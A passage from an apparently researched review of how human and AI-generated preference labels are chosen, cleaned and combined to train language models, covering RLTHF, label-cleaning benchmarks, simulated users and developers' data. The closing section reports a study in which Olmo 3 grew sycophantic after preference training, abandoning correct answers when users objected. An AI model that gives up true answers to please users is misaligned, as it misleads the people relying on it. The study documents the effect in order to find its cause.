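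Computing this score requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict the score. With true answers for 20 per cent of problems, CARE consistently beat training on majority answers and came much closer to the results of training on true answers for every problem. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) applies a related idea to preference pairs. It predicts how much a set of pairs would benefit from human labels and uses that prediction to decide which pairs go to people and which go to an AI judge.

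A judge may also be uncertain about a pair because people disagree about it, and more labels won't resolve that. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates this uncertainty from the kind that more labels can reduce. The test used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Sending people the 10% of pairs with the highest estimates of reducible uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. But picking the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so this simpler rule did about as well.

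### RLTHF step by step

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a full training procedure around choosing preference pairs for people. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task and some criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then computes each pair's reward gap in favour of the answer GPT-4o chose.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model learned, so RLTHF treats it as probably right. A small or negative gap marks a likely error or a hard case.
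4. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o, RLTHF flips the labels without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above these.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look safe. The new model ranks the pairs again, and the cycle repeats.

To reduce human labelling, the researchers ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4 per cent of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

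On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent with human labels for 6 per cent of the data. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent with human labels for 7 per cent. These are still large samples, of about 9,700 and 6,500 labels.

Mixing the same number of randomly chosen human labels into the AI ones improved accuracy much less than RLTHF did. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the pairs, because RLTHF also repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful AI ones. In a version that started with GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds on the dialogue data raised accuracy from 75.0 to 87.7 per cent. Without the repetition and filtering, targeted human labels raised it only to 75.8 per cent. The test with random labels apparently used neither step, so random labels might have done much better with both.

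### Who supplied RLTHF's human labels

The researchers collected no new human labels for these experiments. When RLTHF selected a pair for human labelling, they took the label from an existing dataset that they had altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels that disagreed with its predictions, which were 25 per cent of the dialogue labels and 20 per cent of the summary labels. They treated the altered labels as correct in every experiment.

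The researchers used the full set of human labels to decide which ones to flip, so even a small sample of the altered labels carries information from all of them. This undermines the claim of matching full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the effort, because a developer starting without human labels couldn't get that information with so little annotation.

The altered labels are also easier to predict than people's real choices. People agree on only about 63 per cent of these dialogue pairs, so even an ideal judge could match one person's label at most about 76 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 89.6 per cent therefore does not measure how well RLTHF would predict individual people's choices.

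The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the starting model, giving these win rates:

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, altered | 55.7% | 60.2% |
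| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The RLTHF model did better than models trained on either full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to RLTHF's removal of noisy and biased examples. But Claude may also share some of GPT-4o's preferences, and no people judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the RLTHF model.

### Thirteen ways to find bad labels

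RLTHF's reward gap is one of many signals that might reveal a bad label. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some use GPT-4o to check each label, some use reward models, and others filter by features such as prompt complexity. The methods either remove suspicious pairs or flip their labels, and none collects new labels from people.

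The researchers cleaned four datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels, and trained Llama 3 8B on each version with DPO. The table gives the average score that a reward model not used in the cleaning assigned to each trained model's answers.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o check, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
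| GPT-4o check, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs worked better than flipping their labels in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and removing the pairs whose labels most of the six reward models contradicted worked best on every dataset. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs with contradicted labels and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the label or paying a person to check it would not improve such a pair, so human labellers need the option to reject it.

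The results also cast doubt on RLTHF's altered labels. Flipping labels by reward gap lowered the score on the Anthropic data from 6.00 to 5.25, while Xu and colleagues found that their flips raised the win rate on the same data from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent. The two studies used different models, judges and numbers of flips, so each result could hold for its own set-up.

PrefCleanBench can't show how many bad labels each method found, or how many good ones it removed, because nobody knows which labels were bad. The scores may also favour cleaning by reward models, since another reward model assigns them. GPT-4o's comparisons on 200 prompts per dataset were less one-sided, and the majority vote came first only on HelpSteer2. A method that keeps complex prompts and ignores the labels came first on two datasets, so some of the benefit of cleaning seems to come from better prompts rather than fewer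 wrong labels.

### Active selection and random choice

Active learning lets the model being trained influence which examples get labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, where the policy writes new answers throughout training. The method picked prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then pairs of answers with the largest reward gap implied by the policy. Reward models and GPT-5 models supplied all the labels and judged the results.

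Active selection had no consistent advantage in win rate over picking pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. But it prevented some failures. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness on labels from one of the reward models, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs, mainly because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with actively selected pairs. The study by Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

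Other results are more favourable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports matching or beating fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains in reward-model accuracy over earlier selection methods.

These studies test which pairs are best to train on, not which pairs need a human label. The new methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Such pairs may be good for training, but AI judges are usually most accurate on them, so replacing the AI label with a human one would probably add little.

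Even well-chosen human labels may be worse value than cheap AI labels if the AI labels are accurate enough. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, 530 human labels for examples chosen by active learning cost $44, and 25,000 AI labels cost $29. Three of four classifiers did better with the AI labels, and the fourth did about equally well with either. The study didn't test using the human labels to correct the AI ones.

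### Errors the AI makes with confidence

Selecting pairs by a judge's uncertainty can miss errors that the judge makes confidently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured whether a second judge would catch such errors. They compared Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges assessed essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers used human labels to identify wrong verdicts.

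On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96 per cent of the other judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50 per cent if errors were independent. Checking Jev against one of these judges would flag only about 4 in 100 of its most confident errors. For Perplexity's Decider, a similar model, the share of verdicts that repeated its wrong answer was 86.5 per cent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. The verdicts weren't preferences between two answers, but the result suggests that any method that sends people only the pairs on which judges disagree could miss errors the judges share.

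Confidence still had some value, since Jev and the Decider were wrong more often when they were less confident on six of the seven sets of texts with graded scales. Other judges' confidence has been less useful. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges comparing the relevance of two passages were almost as confident in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones. Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of biased dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained nothing about the bias, but 15 when the description was detailed and its predictions were almost perfect.

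The way a developer measures a judge's confidence also matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two measures on 490 pairs. The first used the probabilities of the judge's output tokens. In pairs where these gave answer A an average 3 per cent chance of winning, A won 31 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead prompted the judge to output a probability as its answer, its lowest estimates averaged 17 per cent, and A won 12 per cent of those pairs. Developers who use token probabilities as soft labels, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, may therefore be training on overconfident labels.

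RLTHF has a similar weakness. The error it is least likely to find is a consistent bias. Suppose GPT-4o always prefers padded answers. The reward model learns from GPT-4o's labels that padding is good, so it gives large positive gaps to the pairs where GPT-4o wrongly chose the padded answer. RLTHF then treats those labels as safe, and people hardly ever see them. People do check a few of the safest-looking pairs at the start, but fewer than 1 in 1,000, which is enough to detect only a gross mismatch.

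### Splitting a budget of 1,000 labels

The remedy is to spend part of the budget on pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset, including those that look safe. Targeted labels still go to suspicious pairs, but every pair has some chance of being checked. As long as the developer knows these chances, the combined sample can still give an unbiased estimate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - a_i)\right)$$

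As before, $a_i$ and $h_i$ are the AI and human labels for pair $i$. The pair is sent to a person with probability $\pi_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person labelled it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\pi_i$ gives more weight to pairs that people were unlikely to check, as in Sargent and colleagues' leaderboard method.

Suppose a judge has labelled 100,000 pairs and is unsure about 10,000 of them. It disagrees with people on 40 per cent of the unsure pairs and 10 per cent of the confident ones, so there are 4,000 disagreements among the unsure pairs and 9,000 among the confident ones. Using all 1,000 human labels on unsure pairs would reveal about 400 disagreements but give no information about the confident pairs, where most of the disagreements are.

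Now suppose the developer draws 800 pairs at random from the whole dataset and another 200 from the unsure group.

| | Unsure pairs | Confident pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Human labels, random and targeted | 80 + 200 | 720 + 0 |
| Probability of a human label | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Weight on each human label | 35.7 | 125 |
| Expected disagreements found | 112 | 72 |
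| Disagreements after weighting | 4,000 | 9,000 |

The weighted total matches the true number, 13,000. Without the weights, 184 disagreements in 1,000 labels would give an estimated rate of 18.4 per cent instead of 13.

The best split depends on how often the judge is confidently wrong, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The next table shows the margin of error for an estimate of how often people prefer the longer answer, calculated with Li and colleagues' variance formula and assuming the true figure is 50 per cent.

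| Random labels | Targeted labels | Confident pairs wrong 1% of the time | Confident pairs wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 800 | 200 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 900 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 1,000 | no valid estimate | no valid estimate |

Targeting 200 labels gives nearly all the benefit when the judge's confidence is a good guide, and does no worse than random sampling when it is a poor one. Targeting 900 is worse than random sampling in both cases, because each of the few labels on pairs the judge is confident about then has a weight of 1,000, and a single unrepresentative label can shift the estimate substantially.

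The same thing happens with real AI labels. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence for political bias, politeness and misinformation in texts that people had already labelled. Sampling texts in proportion to GPT-4o's stated uncertainty often gave very wide margins of error, because some texts with high stated confidence had almost no chance of being checked. Their method mixes this rule with random sampling and sets the proportions by estimating how well the stated uncertainty matches GPT-4o's errors. It was almost never worse than random sampling and sometimes much better.

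The same weights can be used in a debiased training loss, which divides each pair's correction by its probability of getting a human label. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. A language model's training loss isn't convex, so the guarantees don't cover it. The weights also can't be applied afterwards to labels collected with RLTHF, because it sends people the pairs at a set place in its ranking and most other pairs have no chance of being chosen.

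A developer may reasonably target more than 200 labels for training, since a label on an unsure pair is about three times as likely to reveal an error as one on a random pair. But even 1,000 targeted labels would directly correct only about 400 of the 13,000 disagreements. Any larger improvement depends on the model applying those corrections to pairs that nobody checked, and the random sample tests whether it does so correctly. A random sample of this size can still miss rare faults, so a developer who suspects a particular fault should target it as well.

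## Trials with real people after training on simulated ones

The correction methods described so far use human labels to improve one model for everybody. A personalised model instead learns in advance how people's tastes vary, then uses a few choices from one person to adapt its answers to that person. Training such a model on human data would take many labels from each of many people, so some researchers have trained models on simulated people and then tested the models on real ones.

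### Varying the simulation

The approach comes from robotics, where it is called domain randomisation. A robot trained in a simulator with one setting for friction and one for lighting may fail in a real room, where both are slightly different. Engineers can't measure everything about the real room, so they vary the simulator's settings widely and at random during training. The robot then can't rely on any particular setting, and the real room is one more variation.

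In preference training, each simulated person takes the place of a simulated room. The simulated people have to cover the range of real tastes, and their tastes have to correlate roughly as real people's do, so that a model can infer several tastes from one. They don't have to match particular real people, which makes them easier to build than accurate digital twins. The weak correlations that Peng and colleagues found between people and their twins therefore don't rule out this approach.

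Their finding that twins vary too little is more worrying, because the method depends on variety. If the simulated people differ in other ways but all like long answers, a model trained on them learns that everyone does, so it may not adapt when a real person keeps choosing short ones.

### An earlier version for robots

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained reward models on artificial comparisons of robot movements, then adapted them to new tasks. PEBBLE, an existing method that learned each task from scratch, needed about 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, far more than a person would answer. Hejna and Sadigh first trained on ten other tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. They labeled the comparisons using each task's known reward formula.

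This training looks for starting weights $\psi$ from which a small adjustment works well on any of the tasks:

$$\psi' = \psi - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\psi, D)$$

Here $D$ is a set of comparisons for one task, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. Pre-training optimizes $\psi$ so that the loss is low after the adjustment, at $\psi'$. A new task then needs only enough comparisons to make the adjustment. The method solved almost all of six new tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons PEBBLE had used, though its comparisons for these tasks also had artificial labels.

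Human labels caused new problems. The method selected pairs of movements on which several reward models disagreed, but the two movements often looked identical to a person, so people were allowed to skip pairs. Four people, all familiar with this kind of research, each gave 48 labels to teach a simulated arm to reach a point. The method beat PEBBLE for all four. Results got worse when a person's labels matched the true reward less than 75 per cent of the time, though four people are too few to locate that threshold precisely.

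Pre-training can also teach a robot the wrong behavior. Hejna and Sadigh think it encouraged the robot in a door-closing task to grasp the handle first, when pushing the door with its arm would have been enough.

### How FSPO invents people

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, applied domain randomisation to language models. FSPO stands for Few-Shot Preference Optimization. The researchers generated about 1.4 million synthetic preferences for three tasks: writing reviews, explaining things to people with different levels of education, and answering general questions. Only the question-answering model went on to a trial with real people. Its data came from 1,500 invented people and contained about 420,000 preferences, which the researchers built as follows:

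1. They generate 30 short descriptions of people for each combination of age, location and gender.
2. GPT-4o writes questions that anybody might ask, and others that suit a particular trait, such as a question about retirement for an older person.
3. A model lists several viewpoints on each question and writes an answer from each one. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might suggest online videos and another a cooking class.
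4. An AI judge compares the answers as the described person would. If the description doesn't settle the matter, the judge picks a winner at random and adds a detail to the description that explains the choice.
5. The judge labels the person's pairs again using the fuller description. It sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers discard pairs where the order changes the verdict.

The second and third steps add variety, and the last two add detail that helps the judge choose consistently. If a description doesn't mention diet, for example, the judge might prefer vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another, and a model can learn little from such choices.

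Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices in the fourth step also make the invented people less stereotyped, because not every taste comes from the judge. But a randomly added detail may not fit the person's other tastes as it would in a real person. The invented people are probably also too consistent, since real people sometimes answer the same question differently.

### Learning from a few choices

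Each training example shows the model several choices by one invented person, then a new question with two answers. With $D_i$ for the choices of person $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, D_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, D_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, D_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, D_i)}$$

This resembles the DPO loss, but its target is a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. Since two simulated people may prefer opposite answers to the same question, the model can't get both right unless it uses their earlier choices. After training, it adapts to a new person using only that person's choices in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most $2^8$, or 256, kinds of people.

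In a second version, the model writes a description of the person based on their choices, then uses it to answer the question.

The researchers tested both versions on invented people and questions that the model hadn't seen in training. GPT-4o judged the answers using each person's full description. The table shows how often each version beat the base model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Model | Win rate with simulated people |
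|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's preferences, not personalised | 72.4% |
| Untrained, with the person's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | 90.3% |
| Untrained, with the true description in the prompt | 90.9% |

Much of the improvement over the base model doesn't require personalisation, since a model given no information about the person beat the base model 72.4 per cent of the time. FSPO won 65.7 per cent of the time with one choice from each person, 69.3 with two and 72.1 with four. It did better than the unpersonalised model only with eight choices, the largest number in this test.

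### The trial with 25 people

For the human trial, Singh and colleagues recruited participants online, balanced by gender and continent. Each person labelled nine pairs of answers. They then read two answers to each of 11 new questions, one personalised from their labels and one from a baseline model, and chose the one they preferred. The researchers kept the two answers similar in length and format, with the same number of viewpoints.

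In a trial with 25 participants, FSPO won 71.2 per cent of comparisons with the base model and 72.3 per cent of those with a model fine-tuned on answers from the same synthetic data.

The results for real people list plain FSPO and don't mention inferred descriptions, so they should be compared with the 82.6 per cent win rate among simulated people, not the 90.3 per cent. On that comparison, the win rate against the base model is about 11 points lower with real people.

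Some of that drop may come from how the researchers measured the simulated win rate. They left out comparisons where the judge's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, and these were probably the closest calls. If they left out a fifth of the comparisons, and those would have split evenly, the win rate on all comparisons would have been 76 per cent instead of 82.6. Real people had to choose every time, so their close calls were counted. People also make careless choices, but carelessness alone would explain the whole drop only if they picked the answer they liked less about 17 per cent of the time.

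The 275 choices also came from only 25 people, who each answered 11 questions. If all the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points. But someone who likes the model's style may choose its answers repeatedly. In the extreme case where each person's 11 choices contain no more information than one, the margin is about 18 points. The 71.2 per cent result would still exceed the 50 per cent expected if people had no preference, but only by a little more than that margin.

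It's harder to tell whether people liked the personalisation or just the writing. The trial left out the model trained on everyone's preferences, which had won 72.4 per cent of the time with simulated people. The comparison with the fine-tuned model shows that copying answers from the synthetic data wasn't enough, but that model hadn't trained on which answers people preferred. A better control would give each participant some answers based on another person's nine choices. If people liked those as much as answers based on their own choices, the personalisation wouldn't have helped.

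The trial still provides evidence that a comparison of labels can't. Such a comparison might show how often simulated people agree with real ones about existing answers. In the trial, real people judged new answers that the trained model had written for them, so any flaws it had learned from the synthetic data could worsen its results. The model also improved on the baseline without any human labels in its preference training. It used only nine labels from each participant when writing the answers.

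### Human data, simulated data and both

*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) directly compares training on human and simulated users. Its assistant, PASTA, helps people refine an image over five turns. At each turn, PASTA shows four groups of images, and the person picks the group closest to what they had in mind. PASTA uses these picks to choose what to show next.

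About 100 human raters completed more than 7,000 of these five-turn sessions. The researchers used these sessions and larger public datasets of image preferences to build a statistical model of users. The model sorts people into types and predicts which images each type will choose. It predicted the raters' choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers used it to simulate another 30,000 sessions.

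The researchers trained one version of PASTA on the human sessions, one on the simulated sessions and one on both. Human raters then used each version and judged whether the images got better from one turn to the next. The version trained on both did best. The version trained on human sessions alone did better than an untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the one trained on simulated sessions alone did slightly worse than the untrained model.

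The simulated users therefore contained useful information, but training on them alone made the assistant worse, even though they were based on human choices. Training only on FSPO's invented people helped, although they were not based on human choices. One possible reason is that FSPO started from a much weaker model, which had more to gain from any reasonable training.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the statistical model also supplied the satisfaction scores for the human sessions, so the version trained on human data still relied partly on synthetic labels. Second, the combined data contained about five times as many sessions as the human data alone, and Nabati and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller number of extra human sessions would have helped as much as the simulated ones.

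Raters who compared final images directly preferred PASTA's to the untrained model's, a relative improvement of 85 per cent. With an image generator that PASTA hadn't trained on, the improvement was 20 per cent. If these figures measure how many more comparisons PASTA won than the untrained model, PASTA won about 65 in 100 in the first case and about 55 in 100 in the second.

### Simulated users of AI agents

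Developers also use simulated people to test agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes if it leaves the company's database in exactly the right state and gives the customer all the required information. The paper concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for real users.

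Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on all 165 τ-bench tasks, keeping the same agent. They then compared 31 simulators with the human results. For each feature of behaviour, such as how often users are polite, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the human one. If people are polite in 10 per cent of their messages and simulated users in 30 per cent, the score is 50. The table compares two of the simulators with people. The human column shows how closely separate groups of people matched one another.

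| What the score compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| How they ask for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Reactions to the agent's errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

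DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall index of any simulator. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models fine-tuned to behave like users or people scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all the necessary information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas real people objected. This made the tasks easier, and the agent succeeded more often than with real people. Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18 per cent.

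An agent trained with such customers would get little practice at asking for missing details or dealing with complaints. Domain randomisation could help if the simulator produced vague and irritable customers as well as helpful ones. But it would have to vary their behaviour in the ways real customers differ, and giving each customer a different age and job might leave them all equally polite.

A simulated customer can also produce realistic success rates without communicating like a person. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates on easier and harder tasks were almost as close to the human results as those from another group of people, but GPT-4o's communication style scored only 31.5. A developer who checked only success rates would miss this. The human results are also an imperfect standard, because the participants were paid to play customers with assigned goals and may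 have been more patient than someone who had really missed a flight.

### Tastes and values

The FSPO trial covered everyday preferences, such as recommendations, rather than contested questions. Singh and colleagues chose not to use the PRISM dataset for this work partly because some of its prompts concern conspiracy theories or who is right in a war. They considered such questions ethically troubling and unlike what people usually ask an assistant.

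People's own preferences are a good measure of the quality of a podcast recommendation, and a bad recommendation does them little harm. But someone who thinks the moon landing was faked may prefer an answer that agrees with them, and a trial that measures only preferences would count that answer as a success. Singh and colleagues warn that personalisation could reinforce users' biases in this way. Detecting this harm would require other measures, such as whether people's beliefs became less accurate over several months, which a trial of 11 questions in one sitting can't provide.

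Simulated people may also reflect real people's values less accurately than their tastes, since Peng and colleagues' digital twins matched people less well on political questions. Nine choices about films and holidays may not reveal enough about a person's politics to correct such errors.

In a separate test, Singh and colleagues ran FSPO on PRISM. It predicted 82.8 per cent of people's choices, compared with 61.7 per cent for a method that isn't personalised. This suggests that a few choices can reveal something about a person's preferences on contested subjects too. But the model appears to have learned from PRISM's human labels, so the result doesn't show that training on invented people would work as well. The researchers didn't evaluate new answers written for the people in PRISM, because the dataset contains too little information about each person to judge which answers they would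 prefer.

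## What developers report about their own training data

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers trained for a single study. Developers of released models vary in how much they disclose about their preference data. Some publish complete datasets, and others only mention the data in a line of documentation. Some of the most open developers rely almost entirely on synthetic labels, while the largest laboratories still pay for human labels and say little about how they use them.

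### NVIDIA's small human datasets

NVIDIA reported that models generated more than 98 per cent of the data for fine-tuning and preference training of Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024. People annotated about 20,000 examples, half of them for a preference dataset called HelpSteer2. NVIDIA also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 and used it to judge synthetic pairs, so the human ratings influenced training well beyond the examples that people rated.

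NVIDIA has since released more human data, including HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, which has over 40,000 examples. Lambert describes the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent human preference datasets released. Newer NVIDIA models, such as Nemotron Nano 3, still use a mix of AI feedback and human preferences. NVIDIA gets the human preferences from the data company Scale AI.

### How Skywork divided the work

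*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes in detail how people and models can share the labelling. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million of them. Over 99 per cent of the 40 million contain prompts or answers written by models. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

1. People check a set of pairs, which become the "gold" pairs.
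2. The researchers train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and test it on the gold pairs.
3. They look for unchecked pairs similar to the gold ones the reward model found hard. A gold pair it got wrong brings in eight similar pairs, while one it got right with 90 per cent confidence brings in only one.
4. A group of language models labels these new pairs. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs with the human verdicts.

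This is a form of targeted labelling in which models supply most of the extra labels. The researchers used no new human labels for the remaining pairs. They kept a pair's existing label if the reward model agreed with it, and otherwise used the language models to decide. They also filtered pairs with a second reward model, trained only on the gold pairs.

At their reported pace, the human annotators would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels over the whole project, less than 0.5 per cent of the final 26 million pairs.

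### What Skywork's human labels added

Adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to the starting data didn't improve the reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The researchers tested the contribution of human labels in the first of the eight rounds. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it 2.3 points above the starting model's. Guiding the language models with similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

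A further experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes written by language models on how to judge the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions but labelled a different set of pairs in each. Reward models trained on those sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided people could be due to differences between the sets. Most of the benefit of "human" labelling came from people working with AI tools, and neither people nor models achieved much alone.

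The annotators were also mostly checking answers rather than stating preferences. They prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, followed written criteria for each pair, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. For many objective pairs, a language model had marked each answer as correct or incorrect before a person read it. The labels are therefore good evidence that careful checking helps, but weaker evidence about the value of people's preferences. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

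They also had each method relabel the gold pairs. On subjective pairs, language models alone matched the gold label 63 per cent of the time, people without AI tools 76 per cent, and language models guided by human examples 84 per cent. The gold labels came from people using AI tools and written criteria, so they were probably easier for similar methods to match, and the result doesn't show that guided models judge taste better than people do.

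One result appears to conflict with Yeh and Li's finding that removing suspicious pairs works better than flipping their labels. When the Skywork researchers flipped the labels in their discarded data and added those pairs to the training set, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Their filtering may have been more accurate because it used human-checked pairs, but they did little to verify the flipped labels.

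One of the seven benchmarks consists of 16,000 votes by chatbot users. The reward model without flipped pairs scored 77.3 per cent on it, compared with 67.7 per cent for GPT-4o as a judge. The improvement therefore extends to ordinary users' choices, although the ablations don't show how much of it came from human labels. They cover only one of the eight rounds, because repeating them all with and without people would have taken too long.

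### Olmo 3 and a side effect of synthetic pairs

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, list what went into preference training for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model:

| Type of pair | Number | How the developers chose the winner |
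|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | Qwen3-32B wrote the winner and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the loser |
| AI-judged | 125,000 | GPT-4.1 compared answers from a pool of 23 open models |
| Multi-turn | 10,000 | Synthetic conversations |

None of these labels came from people. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), combining delta-learning pairs with AI-judged pairs gave better results than either type alone. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the developers relied on delta learning because there were too few open reasoning models to form a varied pool.

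The AI-judged pairs may matter more than their equal share suggests. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from the same two Qwen models raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by only 0.17 points, while an earlier Olmo preference mix raised it by 3.18. The models in that test were small and already fine-tuned, so Olmo 3 may have gained more from the Qwen pairs.

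Blank and colleagues found that preference training also made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with a user message such as "That's wrong!" The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards.

The delta-learning pairs were the main cause. Training on them alone produced a rate of 35 per cent. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers were the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6 per cent.

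If one model writes every winning answer and another writes every losing one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

Here $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the winning and losing models would write answer $y$. Training on such pairs rewards anything the winning model does more often than the losing model. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which corresponds to a reward of about 3.1 points for giving in. The researchers trained 15 student models on pairs from different teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76 per cent of the variation in how often the students gave in.

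The data contain no obvious examples of the fault. The user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and none of these showed the model abandoning a right answer. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect.

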